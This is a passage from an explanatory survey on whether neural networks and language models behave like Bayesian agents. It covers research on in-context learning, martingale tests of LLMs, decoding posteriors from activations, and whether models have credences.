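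In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with memory on prediction and gambling problems, and found that the networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents. In 2022 Samuel Müller and colleagues used the argument to build a statistical tool that performs a form of amortised inference. They trained a network on many datasets simulated from a chosen prior, so that it could make forecasts for a new dataset without further training.

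Also in 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models, which learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the proposed explanation in *From Drift to Coherence*. The model infers a hidden concept that sums up the examples and bases its next prediction on that concept.

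### Networks compared with exact posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues built tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior and a network couldn't memorise the answers. They mainly tested *transformers*, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes its input in layers and uses a step called *attention* to combine information from different parts of the input.

In one task, a code gives each of 20 symbols a different partner. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and each sequence of pairs uses a new one. The network receives some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of another symbol. An exact Bayesian divides the probability equally among the partners that haven't appeared yet, so after 18 pairs, each of the remaining two gets 1/2.

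Agarwal and colleagues compared the uncertainty in the network's forecasts with the uncertainty in the exact ones. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average, while a network of similar size without attention or memory was off by 1.85 bits. They also compared the probabilities directly, because a network that split its probability evenly between two impossible partners would also have exactly one bit of uncertainty. The transformer misplaced about 2.7% of its probability.

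This result rules out a table with a row for each history, because there are about 4.5 × 10²³ possible histories of ten pairs. But it doesn't rule out a statistic that records only which partners have already appeared. Nothing else in the history matters, and a fixed rule can divide the probability among the remaining partners without assigning a weight to any complete code. Agarwal and colleagues use this fact to explain why an LSTM, an older kind of network with a fixed-size memory, was off by only 0.009 bits.

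A fixed rule has more trouble with their hidden Markov task. Each sequence comes from a new model with five hidden states and five symbols, and starts with a description of that model's probabilities. The network therefore has to apply likelihoods and transition probabilities that it has never met before. The LSTM was off by 0.41 bits, about as much as the network without attention or memory. The best transformer was off by only 0.000075 bits. (Another transformer of about the same size was off by 0.049 bits, so the design alone doesn't guarantee such precision.)

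Agarwal and colleagues trained this transformer on sequences of 20 observations. On longer sequences, its error rose to 0.0125 bits for 30 observations and 0.0288 bits for 50, with no jump after the twentieth observation. They also trained a variant without attention in its last two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits for 20 observations, but 0.56 bits for 30 and 1.79 bits for 50. Testing only sequences of 20 would have suggested that both networks had learned the task.

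The full transformer can't be a table of histories, and it can't work like the counting machine, whose formula suits only one bag. This is still evidence about outputs, and Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim of exact inference to the function the network computes.

A network can also match a Bayesian on inputs of the length it was trained on, then depart systematically from Bayes' rule on longer ones. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, studied transformers that receive a list of counts and estimate the hidden rate behind each one. On lists of the training length, the outputs were close to those of an exact Bayesian. On longer lists, they were closest to those of a *fractional posterior*, which discounts the data by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. The power was roughly the training length divided by the list's length.

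Cannella and colleagues attribute this to the design of these transformers, which ignore the order of the data and respond only to proportions. Suppose we trained such a network on sets of 100 tosses from the original bag. After 51 heads and 49 tails, it would correctly give the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.845. The proportions are the same after 102 heads and 98 tails, so it would give 0.845 again, although the correct probability is 0.967.

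### Testing language models for consistency

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for ordinary text, so researchers often test whether a language model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, which every Bayesian model of exchangeable data has. They gave six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the results of 50 coin tosses and had each model generate more. Among other things, they checked whether heads came up as often in the later generated tosses as in the earlier ones.

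Over 25 generated tosses, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often didn't. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated under other settings.

Such failures could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for half of its 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model lacks the martingale property, it may forecast a different outcome for patient 51 than for patient 100, even though the company knows nothing that distinguishes them.

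Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. That is right if a Bayesian must think the order of the tosses is irrelevant. But someone who thinks the coin might be swapped partway through could fail the same test while updating perfectly. Small errors also add up over long sequences, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, it would go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses, and in 63% of runs of 100.

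Later studies suggest that the drift can be temporary. *Position* (2025) reports that forecasts from networks like those of Müller and colleagues become slightly narrower over the first few simulated observations and then stabilise. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, so that each answer could influence the next. On average, the probabilities of the answers drifted for about five rounds and then settled. They drifted much less when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently.

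As Kim and colleagues say, a stable average doesn't prove that the model has the martingale property. Suppose a rule forecasts heads with probability 0.5 on the first toss, 0.9 after any head and 0.1 after any tail. If we simulate many sequences of tosses from this rule, its average forecast is 0.5 at every toss. But after a head, its forecast is 0.9 and its expected next forecast is 0.82, so its forecasts are not a martingale. Even having the martingale property wouldn't establish that a model has a posterior over biases, because exponential smoothing has the property without such a posterior.

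Another approach is to compare a model's changes of belief with its own likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short texts. In one example, the writer's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the writer prefers "social observers". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each name before and after the evidence, and the probability it gave to the evidence after each name. Bayes' theorem then determines how much the odds between the two names should change.

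Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual changes in log odds ranged from about 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but all of them changed their odds too little. Even for the Qwen model, the typical change was about 48% of what its own likelihoods required. At that rate, one head would raise the probability of the 0.7 coin from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7. A uniform shortfall of this kind doesn't lower the correlation, which would be 1 even if all of a model's changes were half the right size.

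If token probabilities are a fair measure of these models' beliefs, the results rule out exact updating. But a better score wouldn't show that a model was updating rather than looking up stored probabilities, since a table copied from a consistent Bayesian would also pass. Imran and colleagues also tested only models that were small by current standards and hadn't been further trained as assistants.

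*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related measure of how well an observer could predict a model's change of belief from its initial belief alone. Such prediction should be impossible if the model is Bayesian, but it would be easy if models that started out confident always became more so. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends Imran and colleagues' measure to games, applying it both to beliefs that models state and to beliefs decoded from inside them.

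### Decoding a posterior from a network

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. They looked for the posterior over the hidden states in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes while making its forecast. A linear function, which takes weighted sums of the activations, was enough to recover the posterior. The theory of causal states implies that some function can recover all the information that matters for prediction from a perfect forecaster's state, but it doesn't imply that a linear function can.

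These networks had learned only from artificial sequences. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to repeat the result with text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. The directions formed a ring. At each token, the push had a 95% chance of keeping its current direction and a 5% chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on the finished text alone.

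An ideal observer who knew the ring and the writing model's exact probabilities could calculate a posterior over the eight directions and identify the current direction 76% of the time. A linear decoder applied to the new network's activations identified it 58% of the time and accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's posterior.

Jerpelea compared this network with two others. One had learned from text that the language model wrote without any pushing. When this network processed the same test documents, the decoder recovered little of the posterior, so the text alone isn't enough for the decoder to recover it. The other had learned from text in which the direction changed just as often but could jump to any of the seven others. The decoder still accounted for 41% of the variation. So most of what the decoder recovers doesn't depend on knowing the ring, because after enough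 tokens a reader can recognise the current direction without knowing the previous one.

Information about the ring seems to explain the difference between 49% and 41%. Before the first change of direction, when that information is useless, the decoder did equally well on both networks. Jerpelea also averaged the main network's activations for each direction and tried all 2,520 ways of arranging eight points on a ring. The true arrangement fitted these averages best, but it did not stand out for the two comparison networks.

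The network that learned from random jumps may have a posterior too, based on its own transition probabilities. Its posterior would usually agree with the ideal observer's, so the 41% isn't evidence against Bayesian inference. The experiment is good evidence that a network's activations reflect the transition probabilities in its training text. It rules out the possibility that the activations are only a record of the text, but they could still be a running statistic that happens to be easy to decode. Jerpelea didn't test whether the network uses the decoded state.

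### What carries over to new cases

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied how a network's activations are arranged when it has a few familiar hypotheses. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on rolls of three biased dice. Each sequence came from one die, with no label identifying it. After many rolls, the activations in the middle layers settled near a point characteristic of that die, apart from an adjustment for the latest roll. After only a few rolls, they were close to a weighted average of the three dice's points, and the weights closely matched the posterior probabilities of the dice.

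These activations divide the possibilities by hypothesis, which we could not establish from forecasts alone. They also stop changing once it is clear which die is being rolled, whereas a bare count would keep growing with more rolls. Yan and colleagues found similar patterns for Markov chains and linear regression.

They then tested the networks on dice that were not used in training. Three dice produced 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rarer dice produced the rest. Networks trained with only a few rare dice forecast as if every new die were one of the training dice. Networks trained with many rare dice based their forecasts on how often each face had come up. These two methods would also give different forecasts for coins. After 51 heads in 100 tosses, a network that treated the coin as one of the two kinds in the bag would forecast heads with probability 0.638, while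 one that used Laplace's rule of succession would forecast about 0.51.

The two methods use almost separate parts of the activations. Deleting the part used for new dice removed 96% of the network's benefit from seeing earlier rolls of a new die, but only 4% of its benefit for a familiar one. So a single network can work much like the posterior machine on familiar dice and more like a counting machine on new ones. Both methods can be as-if Bayesian, since using frequencies approximates what a Bayesian with a prior over all possible dice would do.

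The pattern did not hold when Yan and colleagues hid a balanced string of 20 brackets among random digits. The activations encoded the entire sequence of brackets so far, rather than settling near one point for each string. That sequence explained about 97% of their variation, while the number of unclosed brackets explained between 16% and 42%. If all balanced strings are equally common, the number of unclosed brackets and the position in the string are enough to predict the next bracket, so the network stored more than prediction required, as the table machine does.

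A harder test is whether a network can combine evidence in a situation where it was never trained to do so. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One setting is the same problem as the original bag. A *cause* has two equally probable values, like the two kinds of coin, and two *effects* each match it with probability 0.7, like two tosses. The network receives one symbol for the cause and one for each effect, in random order. Two other settings have matching probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and each setting has its own symbols.

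Mohammadpour and Franke trained each network in three settings, but in one of them it never practised predicting the cause after seeing both effects. It could still learn how to predict the cause from a single effect in that setting, and how to combine two effects in the other two. A lookup table built from the training data would have no entry for the missing case, and separate formulas learned for each setting wouldn't cover it either.

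In the missing case, the networks' forecasts were far closer to the exact posterior than random forecasts were, but their errors were about ten times as large as those over all cases. They gave a single effect the right weight. Two matching effects should change the log odds by exactly twice as much as one, but the networks changed them by less.

Tracing the calculation explained the shortfall. After the attention step, one direction in the activations showed which value of the cause the evidence favoured, and it was neutral if the two effects disagreed. A second matching effect didn't move the activations any further in that direction. In terms of coins, one head and two heads would look the same at this point, although the posteriors are 0.7 and 0.845. Only a later step, which rescales the activations, distinguished them by amplifying the evidence more when there were two effects, and in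 the missing case it amplified the evidence too little.

Mohammadpour and Franke describe this mechanism as genuine Bayesian inference for the task. It resembles a count in that the network keeps the direction of the evidence and its amount separate until near the end. But a bare statistic with one fixed formula couldn't explain how the same method works across settings, including the case that was missing from training. Mohammadpour and Franke kept the version of each network that came closest to the exact Bayesian answers on examples outside the training data, so the results are better evidence of what such networks can learn than of what they typically learn.

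Intervening on a decoded state provides evidence about whether the network uses it. Yan and colleagues substituted random mixtures of the familiar dice, and Mohammadpour and Franke pushed activations in the direction that favours one value of the cause. In both cases, the forecasts changed roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

### Do language models literally have credences?

Researchers often report how confident a language model is that something is true. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such reports mean, whether they could be true, and whether we can use current methods to find out if they are.

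They argue that researchers usually mean these reports literally. Researchers attribute confidence in claims that aren't about tokens, such as the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, so "the model is 75% confident" isn't always shorthand for the probability of the next token. They also say they want to build models that are honest about their own confidence, which suggests they care about what goes on inside a model and not only whether its probabilities are useful. Some explicitly warn that a model could be *calibrated*, so that 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true, just by imitating a calibrated person.

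Statements that attribute credences to language models can be literal and still be false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that the models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They think the best argument would be that credences explain what the models can do, much as Rescorla argues from the success of Bayesian models of perception. But a model might instead succeed at a spatial task, for example, by using statistical patterns in language.

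Researchers can also use a model's activations to tell, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street point out that this would be possible even if the activations represented desires, provided those desires were correlated with the truth. And a state that distinguishes true from false need not represent degrees of confidence.

Whether these doubts hold depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street take researchers who ascribe credences to mean inner states that help cause behaviour, and they reject the reading that credences merely summarise choices. An interpretivist could say that a model has credences without such inner states, as long as ascribing credences to it explained its behaviour better than simpler accounts did.

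Even if language models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods measure them. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But a model's output is partly random, so a single answer might not reflect its credence. Asking many times and counting the answers avoids this problem but introduces others.

For example, the results depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours more probable tokens. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and says "yes" 70% of the time at the usual training temperature of 1. At 0.5, it would say "yes" 84.5% of the time. Seeing a second head would raise the probability of the 0.7 coin by the same amount, but lowering the temperature adds no evidence. Keeling and Street suggest removing this distortion by using the training temperature and not excluding any tokens. We would still need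 a reason to think that the frequencies of a model's answers reflect its credences.

A third method reads the probabilities of tokens such as "True" directly. Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of pieces of text, and that it is unclear how to get from them to confidence in what a sentence says. Imran and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own study, which uses the probability of a phrase as a stand-in for a belief.

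Yan and colleagues have since found internal states in a language model that do seem to come in degrees. They gave a version of Llama 3.1 a growing list of statements by one of three invented characters, then examined its activations just before the next statement. As the list grew from 0 to 128, the weight on the right character rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This partly answers the worry about degrees, but nobody knows the exact posterior in this case, and Yan and colleagues didn't test whether changing these weights would change what the model writes.
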